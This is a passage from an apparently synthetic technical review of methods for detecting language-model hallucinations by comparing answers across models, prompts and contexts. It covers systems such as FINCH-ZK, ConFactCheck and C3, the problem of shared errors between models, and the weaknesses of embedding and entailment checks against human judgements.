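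A second model's answer may contain the correct fact or a different mistake. Either way, it will contradict the first model's answer, which makes the error visible.

### Checking and correcting an answer with four models

*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes FINCH-ZK, a system from Amazon Web Services that checks a model's answer against answers from several models and then corrects it.

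The system prepares seven versions of the prompt. One is the original, one asks for step-by-step reasoning and one asks for at least 1,000 words. A language model writes the other four by rephrasing the question, adding sentences before or after it, or splitting it into smaller questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 then take turns until they have written ten comparison answers.

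Next, a judge model, Claude 3 Haiku, compares each sentence of the original answer with each comparison answer. It replies "no" if they directly contradict each other, "neutral" if the comparison answer has too little on the subject, and "yes" otherwise. With the number of each verdict in the formula, the sentence's score is

Score = (4 × no + 0.5 × neutral) ÷ (4 × no + neutral + 2 × yes)

If three answers contradict a sentence, five support it and two don't mention it, the score is 13 ÷ 24 = 0.54. A sentence counts as accurate if it scores 0.33 or less, contradicted if it scores 0.67 or more, and doubtful in between. A sentence that none of the ten answers mentions scores 0.50, so it counts as doubtful.

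FINCH-ZK rewrites both doubtful and contradicted sentences. The judge summarises the objections to each one, and the model that wrote the answer corrects only those sentences. In a second pass, the same model rewrites the whole answer using the comparison answers. In the paper's example, a biography of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport said his doctorate was from Berkeley. The first pass changed this to Brandeis, which is correct, and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The second pass added mentions of LaTeX, several awards and other facts.

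### How much the other models contribute

Goel and colleagues tested error detection on FELM, a set of 847 ChatGPT answers in which people had labelled the factual errors. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Method | Sentences | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge, no other text | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4 as judge, with retrieved documents | 48.3 | 56.9 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 46.8 | 62.0 |
| FINCH-ZK | 49.2 | 65.1 |

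FINCH-ZK beat SelfCheckGPT by two to three points. But ChatGPT had written the answers and the SelfCheckGPT baseline took its samples from Claude 4 Sonnet, so the baseline was already comparing different models. The experiment therefore shows the gain from using several other models rather than one. It did not compare either approach with checking ChatGPT against itself.

The ablations, which change one part of the system at a time, support the same conclusion. When Claude 4 Sonnet wrote all the comparison answers, FINCH-ZK's F1 for whole answers fell from 65.1 to 62.0, and its F1 for sentences barely changed. Changes to the judging had much larger effects. Replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Llama 4 Scout as the judge raised the F1 for whole answers to 76.3, while judging each answer as a whole instead of sentence by sentence lowered it to 46.5. Using 3 or 20 comparison answers instead of 10 made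 almost no difference.

The correction experiment gives better evidence for using other models. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Claude 4 Sonnet chose the right option 71.7% of the time on its own and 75.8% after correction, a difference of only eight questions. Correction brought no gain when all the comparison answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, but with three comparison answers from the mixed group, accuracy fell to 69.7%.

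Llama 4 Maverick improved more, from 68.2% to 76.8%. Some of the gain may come from copying a better model, since Claude 4 Sonnet helped write the comparison answers. SelfCheckGPT reached 75.8%, only two fewer correct answers, using samples from Claude 4 Sonnet alone and an added correction step.

Goel and colleagues also had a language model judge the full responses against the dataset's explanations. It accepted 90.9% of Llama's corrected responses, although only 76.8% had the right option. Unless the program that extracted the options missed many correct ones, the judge accepted a wrong final answer in at least 14% of the responses.

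In a separate test on 50 everyday questions, people preferred the corrected answer 42 times. The corrected answers were about 50% longer than the originals, so people may partly have preferred the extra detail. Detection alone cost 36 times as much as writing the original answer, and adding correction raised this to 40 times.

### Asking about one fact at a time

ConFactCheck avoids generating whole new answers by asking about individual facts. Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Is the Key*, give the example of an answer saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. The check has four steps:

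1. A tagging program picks out names, dates and numbers as key facts, here "Argentina", "World Cup" and the three years.
2. A small language model writes a question for each key fact, such as when Argentina won the World Cup.
3. The original model, or a different one, answers each question without seeing the original text.
4. GPT-4.1 mini decides whether each new answer matches the key fact.

The new answer gives the last year as 2022, so ConFactCheck flags the years and accepts the other two facts. It then uses a statistical test to check how confidently the model produced each accepted fact, and flags the fact if the probabilities of the model's five most likely tokens are too close to equal. A sentence's score is the share of its key facts that are flagged.

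The table compares how well ConFactCheck and the prompted version of SelfCheckGPT find false answers or sentences, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The first three datasets contain questions with short answers, and WikiBio is the set of GPT-3 biographies from the original SelfCheckGPT experiment.

| Model used for checking | Method | NQ Open | HotpotQA | WebQA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
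| Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ConFactCheck | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SelfCheckGPT | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ConFactCheck | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

ConFactCheck was better in three of the eight comparisons, worse in four and equal in one, but it uses less compute. On NQ Open it averaged 3.8 model calls, compared with 20 resampled answers for SelfCheckGPT, and with Llama it took 9.5 seconds instead of 13.4.

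When the researchers picked random words as the key facts instead of names, dates and numbers, the scores barely changed, staying within 0.02 of the originals on the three question sets. Perhaps most words in a short answer are connected to its main fact.

Checking answers with a second model did not clearly help either. When Qwen checked Llama's answers, it scored 0.71 on NQ Open and 0.63 on WebQA, slightly below the 0.73 and 0.66 that Llama got by checking itself. When Llama checked Qwen's answers, it scored 0.81 and 0.70, compared with 0.80 and 0.71 when Qwen checked itself. Both models are small and have gaps in their knowledge, so when they disagree, the checker may be wrong.

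### When agreement is evidence of truth

A second model's support is evidence for a claim only if that model supports true claims at a higher rate than false ones. Suppose one model's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and a second model supports 90% of the true claims. The fewer of the 100 false claims the second model also supports, the stronger the evidence its support provides.

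| False claims the second model supports | Supported claims that are true | Supported claims that are false | Share of supported claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 810 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 810 | 50 | 94.2% |
| 90% | 810 | 90 | 90.0% |

In the first row, the second model's support reduces the chance of error from 10% to 0.6%. If the models share half of the errors, the chance is still 5.8%. In the last row it stays at 10%, so agreement there provides no evidence of correctness.

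Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

Shared error rate = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, the share that both accept is 0.5% when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, it is 2.9%, almost six times as high. It can't exceed 5%, which it reaches when the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

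Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on whether claims were true. When they used one kind of classifier to read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example above, that difference would lower the shared error rate only from 2.9% to 2.2%. In their data, the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another classifier it did not fall at all. Choosing a checker from another developer is therefore not enough to make its errors independent.

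On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted in their yes-or-no outputs were false. On a set of simple statements, such as comparisons of numbers, the figure was below 3%.

Even without knowing the truth, we can detect some shared errors. For example, we can ask two models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, because the two statements cannot both be true. But if both accept only the false statement, we cannot distinguish their shared error from agreement on the truth by comparing their answers.

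Agreement is also stronger evidence of truth when there are many plausible wrong answers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked academic references that language models had produced. Of the titles cited by a single model, 16.5% matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more. A model can invent a title in many ways, so two models rarely invent the same one.

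Two models that both miss a multiple-choice question may choose the same wrong option, since there are usually only three and some are more tempting than others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%), compared with the 31% expected by chance given how often each model chose each option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched on 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12, too few to rule out chance. Errors in the answer key could explain some of the matches, since two models that were both right would appear to share a mistake.

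Agreement is more convincing when more models share it, but they can still all be wrong. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on an answer marked wrong for 6 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and for none of 530 mathematics problems. Four of the six were real errors, and each came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as reporting the enthalpy of a reaction per mole.

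When a model invents a birthplace in an ordinary answer, a second model is unlikely to produce the same town by accident, just as it is unlikely to invent the same reference. A popular misconception is more like a tempting wrong option, and both models may repeat it because they may have read it many times.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Two accurate models may still be the better pair because they make fewer mistakes overall, but their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than their separate error rates suggest.

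On questions of interpretation, models can agree with one another more than with people. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify why students made mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the human consensus was 0.52 to 0.60.

### Two different wrong answers

Some studies call two answers "consistent" when they are equally correct, even if they don't say the same thing. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, use this meaning in SLAQ, a test that asks for the same fact in two ways. The model first answers five questions on a topic separately, then answers a longer question that combines all five. The test covers 600 topics and 3,000 facts.

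SLAQ counts the two answers to a question as aligned if both are right or both are wrong. One of its examples is the dates of the First Punic War, 264 to 241 BCE. If a model answers "264 to 243 BCE" to the short question and "264 to 241 AD" within the longer answer, the pair counts as aligned because both are wrong, though an entailment check would find a contradiction.

| Short answer | Same fact in the long answer | SLAQ | Entailment check |
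|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | aligned | entailment |
| Right | Wrong | not aligned | contradiction |
| Wrong | The same wrong dates | aligned | entailment |
| Wrong | Different wrong dates | aligned | contradiction |

SLAQ's definition suits its purpose of distinguishing facts that a model hasn't learned from facts that it has learned but fails to produce in a longer answer. If both answers are wrong, the model probably hasn't learned the fact, whether or not the two answers match.

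The 16 models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 12 billion parameters. Nearly all of them were aligned on 73% to 78% of the facts. To show how much of this alignment was shared failure, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also scored each fact 1 if both answers were right, −1 if both were wrong and 0 if only one was right. The average score was negative for every model, between −0.01 and −0.51.

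For a model with an alignment of 75% and an average of −0.20, both answers are right for 27.5% of the facts and both are wrong for 47.5%. An entailment check would accept every pair of right answers, but only those pairs of wrong answers that match. The measured consistency could therefore be anywhere from 27.5% to 75%, depending on how often the model repeats the same mistake.

Most of the mismatches were facts that a model got right when asked separately and wrong in the longer answer. Accuracy fell steadily with position, from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. A check that compares a long answer with answers to short questions, as ConFactCheck does, can use this difference because the short answers are more likely to be right.

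### Separating consistency from accuracy

Right answers to the same factual question normally agree, so a model that becomes more accurate also becomes more consistent. But a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Ding collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA. GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini, but GPT-4.1's most common answer was right only 48% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4.1 mini's. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

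*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B, recall more facts if they work through a question in other languages before answering. This improved both accuracy and consistency across languages, so the researchers ran a test to separate the two effects and find out whether consistency improved only because accuracy did.

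They sorted pairs of answers to the same question in two languages into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. They then calculated how consistent the new method would be if the answers in each group agreed as often as they had before. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Pairs, old method | Pairs, new method | Pairs that agreed under the old method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 65% | 98% |
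| One right | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 20% | 30% |

The old method's consistency is 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.59. With the new method's proportions, the same calculation gives 0.70. If the observed consistency is 0.76, accuracy explains 11 points of the 17-point increase and leaves 6 unexplained.

Diskind and colleagues found that their most thorough method, which works through each question in many languages and combines the answers, also gained six points beyond what accuracy explained. The unexplained gain was 4.3 points for a method that uses less computation, in which the model chooses one language to reason in.

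These extra points of agreement may not be an improvement. Two right answers almost always agree already, and a right answer seldom agrees with a wrong one, so much of the increase probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. The model may now be giving the same wrong answer in more languages. Someone who wants predictable behaviour might welcome this, but it makes errors harder to find by comparing answers.

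### Does an answer survive a change of context?

Another way to expose weakly held answers is to change the text around the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (August 2026), Wu, Jiang and Aragam preceded each question with a sentence on the same topic that didn't give away the answer. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they added that an artist might release an EP during any year of their career.

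The C3 score measures how similar 30 answers to the original question are to 30 answers to versions with added sentences. It is 1 minus the distance between the two sets and ranges from 0 to 1. The table compares the AUROC of C3 for identifying correct answers with that of ordinary agreement among resampled answers, averaged over 16 models that included Llama and Mistral models of several sizes.

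| Benchmark | Type of task | Resampled answers | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Arithmetic | 0.861 | 0.917 |
| FActScore | Biographies | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.812 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 0.643 | 0.722 |
| MMLU | High-school statistics | 0.577 | 0.597 |

C3 did better on all six benchmarks, though by only 0.015 on biographies, the task closest to comparing long factual answers. The score measures whether the added sentences change the spread of answers, not whether the answers agree. A model that guesses at random among four options, with or without the added sentences, would in principle get a high score because the spread of its guesses stays the same.

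Wu and colleagues used C3 and accuracy to sort the benchmark questions into four groups. Models answered "mastered" questions correctly and consistently, while their correct answers to "brittle" questions changed easily with the context. They did badly on both "unlearned" and "biased" questions, but their answers to the biased ones were stable. The statistics questions included a large cluster of these stable errors, which may explain why both scores in the table are so close to chance for that subject.

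## How automatic consistency scores compare with people's judgements

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well a score separated true claims from false ones, which tests consistency only indirectly. A more direct test is to ask people whether two answers mean the same thing and compare their judgements with the score. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,976 people in *Estimating LLM Consistency*.

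### What people rated

Wu and colleagues used 100 prompts. Half were questions about short texts from a dataset called CoQA, and the other half were requests that real users had sent to chatbots, from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each prompt went to Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B or Mistral 7B, which answered it ten times. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so there were 4,500 pairs in all, 2,938 of them unique. (The paper also gives a figure of 756 unique pairs, but that doesn't fit the number of ratings.)

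Each participant rated five pairs of whole answers, for a total of 14,880 ratings. The scale ran from 0 for "completely dissimilar" to 5 for "completely equivalent". A 4 meant that only unimportant details differed, and a 3 meant that some important information differed or was missing. For each pair, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest.

This scale has no level for contradiction. Suppose one answer gives a drug's dose, a second gives a different dose and a third doesn't mention the dose. A careful participant could rate both the second and the third as a 3 against the first. The ratings therefore measure similarity of meaning, which is related to factual consistency but different from it.

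The participants agreed moderately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72). The researchers calculated alpha after dropping the highest and lowest ratings, so it would almost certainly be lower for all the ratings. Carelessness probably caused some of the disagreement. In a side experiment with 20 people, three rated identical answers below 5, and one of them gave a 0.

### How closely the scores matched

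The researchers first compared the ratings with four automatic scores: BERTScore, BLEU, ROUGE and the similarity of embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). The table gives Spearman correlations, which are 1 if a score ranks the pairs in the same order as people do and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Model | Prompts | BERTScore | BLEU | ROUGE | USE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
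| Gemma 2 9B | CoQA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Real requests | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CoQA | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Real requests | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Mistral 7B | CoQA | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B | Real requests | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| All three | Both | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Overall, counting shared words worked about as well as comparing embeddings, probably because the answers were short, averaging 53 tokens, and the CoQA questions usually had only one sensible answer. All four scores did worse on the real requests than on CoQA for Gemma's and Llama's answers, and three of the four did worse for Mistral's.

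Repeated answers may also have raised the correlations. Only about half of Gemma's and Llama's pairs were unique, compared with 89% of Mistral's. Any reasonable score will be high for two identical answers, so if the correlations included such pairs, they overstate how well the scores work on answers that differ.

The researchers then scored each answer by its average similarity to the other nine answers to the same prompt. When they measured similarity with USE, the scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.80. They also tested semantic entropy and 16 scores calculated from the model's logits, which reflect how certain it was of each token. None of the 16 matched USE alone, but a weighted combination of all 16 did, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.81 for USE.

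Wu and colleagues propose this combination as a new measure. It took 0.0044 seconds to score 1,000 answers, compared with 23 seconds for USE, and once trained it doesn't need resampled answers. However, the researchers had fitted it to human ratings, which gave it an advantage over USE. It also requires access to the logits. It never compares the text of two answers, so it can predict that a model's answers will vary, but not which facts they will disagree about.

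Semantic entropy was the only score in the study that used entailment. It used a RoBERTa classifier to test whether whole answers entailed each other, and it matched people's ratings less well than the new measure did. One possible reason is that it can put two long answers in separate groups even if they differ in only one detail.

None of the scores worked claim by claim, so the study doesn't show how well a support score or two-way consistency would match people's judgements. The only such comparison described so far is by Kim and colleagues, who inspected 50 pairs themselves and preferred entailment.

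A claim-level score might help with some of the largest mismatches. People rated the consistency of Mistral's answers to a request for a unique dessert recipe at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while USE gave 0.63. Recipes for two different desserts share a lot of vocabulary, but neither entails the other. The claim extractor would need to keep instructions, though, because a strict one would discard most of a recipe. Wu and colleagues recommend testing consistency scores against human ratings more often, and on real prompts.

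### High similarity in ConsistencyAI

Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistencyAI*, used embeddings to test whether models give different facts to different people. Each prompt described an invented user, or persona, including their age, sex, home town, job and education. It then asked for five facts about a topic, such as abortion access or the US trade deficit. The researchers ran 37,500 requests in November 2025, one for each combination of 25 models, 15 topics and 100 personas.

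They turned each answer into an embedding with Sentence-BERT and calculated the cosine similarity between answers to different personas. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and is 1 when the directions are identical. The average over all models was 0.8555. Grok 4 scored highest, at 0.9137, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest, at 0.6719.

Banyas and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the models are fairly consistent about facts. But each comparison was between two lists of five facts about the same topic, written by the same model. Such lists would probably have similar embeddings even if many of the facts differed. The researchers report no entailment test and no comparison with human judgements, so we can't tell what share of the facts agreed at a similarity of 0.8555. They use that figure as a benchmark for other models, but it is only the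 average of the 25 models they tested.

The trade deficit had the highest similarity of any topic, at 0.9245. Banyas and colleagues suggest that models do well on it because the US government publishes standard monthly figures. The score could also be high because two lists of import and export figures have similar embeddings even when the figures differ.

Embeddings can also exaggerate differences. When asked whether the US–Mexico border was secure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave simpler answers to personas under 21, with analogies such as showing a library card. These answers formed a separate cluster, although an analogy need not change the facts. An entailment check on the extracted claims could have shown whether the facts also differed.

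The benchmark includes a useful control that the study of health answers in four languages lacked. Each model answered a question about genetically modified food 100 times for the same persona. For 20 of the 25 models, answers to different personas were less similar than these repeated answers, so the persona seems to have had some effect beyond ordinary variation. When the researchers compared which names of people, places and organisations the answers mentioned, only 14 models varied more across personas than in the control. The control covers just one topic and one persona, so it is a rough baseline for the other 14 topics.

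### One changed word

Embedding similarity can miss negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine embedding models, the average similarity was 0.89 for the paraphrase and 0.95 for the negation. Eight models scored the negation higher, and the ninth scored the two equally.

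Part of the problem is how similarity is defined. Cao points out that the standard scale, which Wu and colleagues used, mainly measures whether two texts share a topic and details. A sentence and its negation are almost identical by that standard.

Embedding models also have trouble with numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The embedding of the correct answer was closer to the question's 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With four-digit numbers, accuracy was 50%. The test left out dates, but most years have four digits, so models may have the same trouble with them. This task was also harder than noticing that two numbers differ, because the embedding had to reflect which number met the condition.

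Embeddings do reflect some of these changes. In *MOLDCAST*, Banerjee and Usbeck (2026) collected pairs of Wikipedia sentences in which an edit had changed a fact, usually a number. They paraphrased each sentence by translating it into German and back. The paraphrase's embedding was closer to that of the edited version than to that of the original in only 1.2% of cases. However, they kept only paraphrases that preserved every number and capitalised word, so most paraphrases probably stayed close to the original wording.

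Rewording can affect the similarity score more than a contradiction does, because a person may reverse an instruction by changing one word but change nearly every word when restating it faithfully. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed meaning. It flagged rewrites with a similarity below 0.60 and missed all 56 harmful changes, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96.

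A single change may have even less effect in a long text. For a sentence of about 45 words, *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 between two versions that differed only by the addition of "very well", and 0.98 after one of them was negated.

An entailment check treats such a change differently. Suppose two answers each give five facts about a town and differ only on the year the railway arrived, which is 1871 in one and 1878 in the other.

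| Second answer | Support score in each direction | Claims contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Same five facts, reworded | 1.00 | 0% |
| Railway arrived in 1878 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Fact about a school instead of the railway | 0.80 | 0% |

The embedding similarity could easily be highest for the answer with the wrong year, since only one digit has changed.

The figures in the table depend on the entailment verdicts being right. Frias replaced embeddings with an NLI classifier, which reached an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of instructions but only 0.53 on a set written separately. The second set had just 40 examples, so the result is imprecise, but the gap is a reason not to rely on a test with only one source of text.

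The choice of checker also affects how many correct answers are wrongly flagged. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) set several detectors to catch about 95% of the false answers in the HaluEval dataset. At that setting, OpenAI's embeddings wrongly flagged 100% of the correct answers, a group of NLI classifiers flagged 57%, and GPT-4 as a judge flagged 7%.

### An early test on health claims

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Health-related Queries with Presuppositions* (Kaur, Choudhury and Pruthi, 2023) compares entailment verdicts with human labels. The study tests whether models go along with false beliefs in a question. For example, ChatGPT correctly denied that vegetarians are unaffected by COVID-19, but supported the claim when asked to write an article about this "fact".

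The researchers asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Bing Copilot about each health claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that presented the claim as true. An entailment model then labelled each whole answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral.

Several candidates for the entailment model were tested on 463 claim-answer pairs whose labels all the human annotators agreed on. GPT-3.5 did best, with an F1 score of 0.90, just ahead of GPT-4 at 0.88. Four classifiers trained on a standard NLI dataset scored between 0.51 and 0.59. They were given only the five sentences most similar to the claim, because some could not process a whole answer.

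GPT-3.5's F1 score was 0.95 for agreement, but 0.80 for neutral and 0.81 for disagreement. It gave too few neutral verdicts, finding 74% of the neutral answers, and reported disagreement too often. In a comparison of two answers, a model that made this mistake would report omissions as contradictions. GPT-3.5's F1 scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 depending on the prompt.

These results look better than they would on ordinary answers because the test used only pairs with full agreement. In the main round of labelling, three crowd workers judged each of 600 pairs, and all three agreed on only 64%. When the researchers labelled a smaller set themselves, many of their disagreements were over answers that gave arguments both for and against the claim. GPT-3.5 also had trouble with these answers, so the selection removed many of the hardest cases.

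Suppose a checker is right on 90% of the pairs with full agreement and 60% of the others. Its accuracy on all the pairs would be

0.64 × 0.90 + 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.79

At least two of the three workers agreed on 97.9% of the pairs, so the researchers could also have reported results against the majority label. Some ambiguous answers have no single correct label, but a consistency check still has to process them.

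Errors in the verdicts can also make models look less consistent than they are. Kaur and colleagues counted a model as consistent on a claim only if its answers to all five versions got the same label. Bing Copilot was consistent on 61% of claims, GPT-4 on 53%, ChatGPT on 39% and InstructGPT on 25%. If a checker is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, all five verdicts will be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so even a perfectly consistent model could score around 60%. The checker probably repeats some of its errors on answers about the same claim, which would make the effect smaller, but these models may well have been more consistent than reported.

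### What a direct evaluation needs

None of these studies directly tests a claim-by-claim comparison of two answers. Such a test would need pairs of real answers, because people and models tend to write artificial contradictions in a recognisable style. Banerjee and Usbeck showed this on three benchmarks for finding contradictory passages. When they replaced what their system had learned about each query with an average over all queries, the system kept 79% to 95% of its advantage over plain embedding similarity, which means it had largely learned what a contradiction looks like without comparing the two texts.

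People would then have to label every claim in each answer as entailed, contradicted or not mentioned by the other answer. Labelling only one answer's claims would miss what that answer leaves out. For example, some test answers in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) are correct in every claim but cover only half of the reference answer. The round-trip translation check on thirty languages doesn't provide these labels.

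At least two people should label each claim, and the researchers should report how well the labellers agreed before resolving differences. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) did this for 70 pairs of medical claims and quotations. Its two annotators agreed with a DeepSeek model (kappa 0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85). Gupta and colleagues had two people label pairs of short facts to check the matching step of ConFactCheck, with a kappa of 0.76 to 0.91. Agreement would probably be lower if people had to compare each claim with a whole answer.

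Claim detection and entailment also need separate error rates. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 contradictions. One system extracts the relevant claim in 80 cases and recognises 90% of those as contradictions, while another extracts it in 95 cases and recognises 76%. Both find 72 contradictions, but the first system mainly needs a better extractor and the second a better entailment test.

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) shows how errors in choosing claims can get mixed up with errors in judging whether sources support them. Experts and a language model first chose their own claims to check against cited sources. They often chose different ones, so the researchers repeated the test with the claims fixed in advance. This time, the model and the human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim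 that the researchers did not.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a system finds contradictions, because they are usually rare. If 4% of claims are contradicted, a checker that never reports a contradiction is still 96% accurate. An evaluation should therefore report what share of the contradictions a system finds and what share of its reported contradictions are real.

Existing studies cover different parts of this evaluation. *LongRecall* (2025), for instance, collected human judgements on 80 pairs of reference and generated facts from each of two datasets. These judgements help with detecting omissions.

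| Study | What people judged | What is missing for a two-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Similarity of two whole answers | Labels for individual claims and contradictions |
| Kaur and colleagues | Whether an answer agrees with a health claim | Claims from a second answer, and ambiguous cases |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whether two short facts match | Whole answers as premises |
| *LongRecall* | Whether a generated fact matches a reference fact | Labels in the other direction |
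| *Verifiable by Construction* | Whether a quotation supports a claim | A second answer |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | Whether a source supports a claim | A second answer, and labels in both directions |

The closest match for claim detection is the set of 6,490 sentences that Metropolitansky and Larson used to evaluate Claimify. The human check on health answers in four languages used pairs of real answers, but it compared whole parts of the answers and did not separate contradictions from omissions.

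Wu and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could label the claims in a sample of the same answers and calculate support scores in both directions. They could then test whether these scores match the existing ratings better than embeddings do, and count how often people gave a high rating to two answers that contradict each other.
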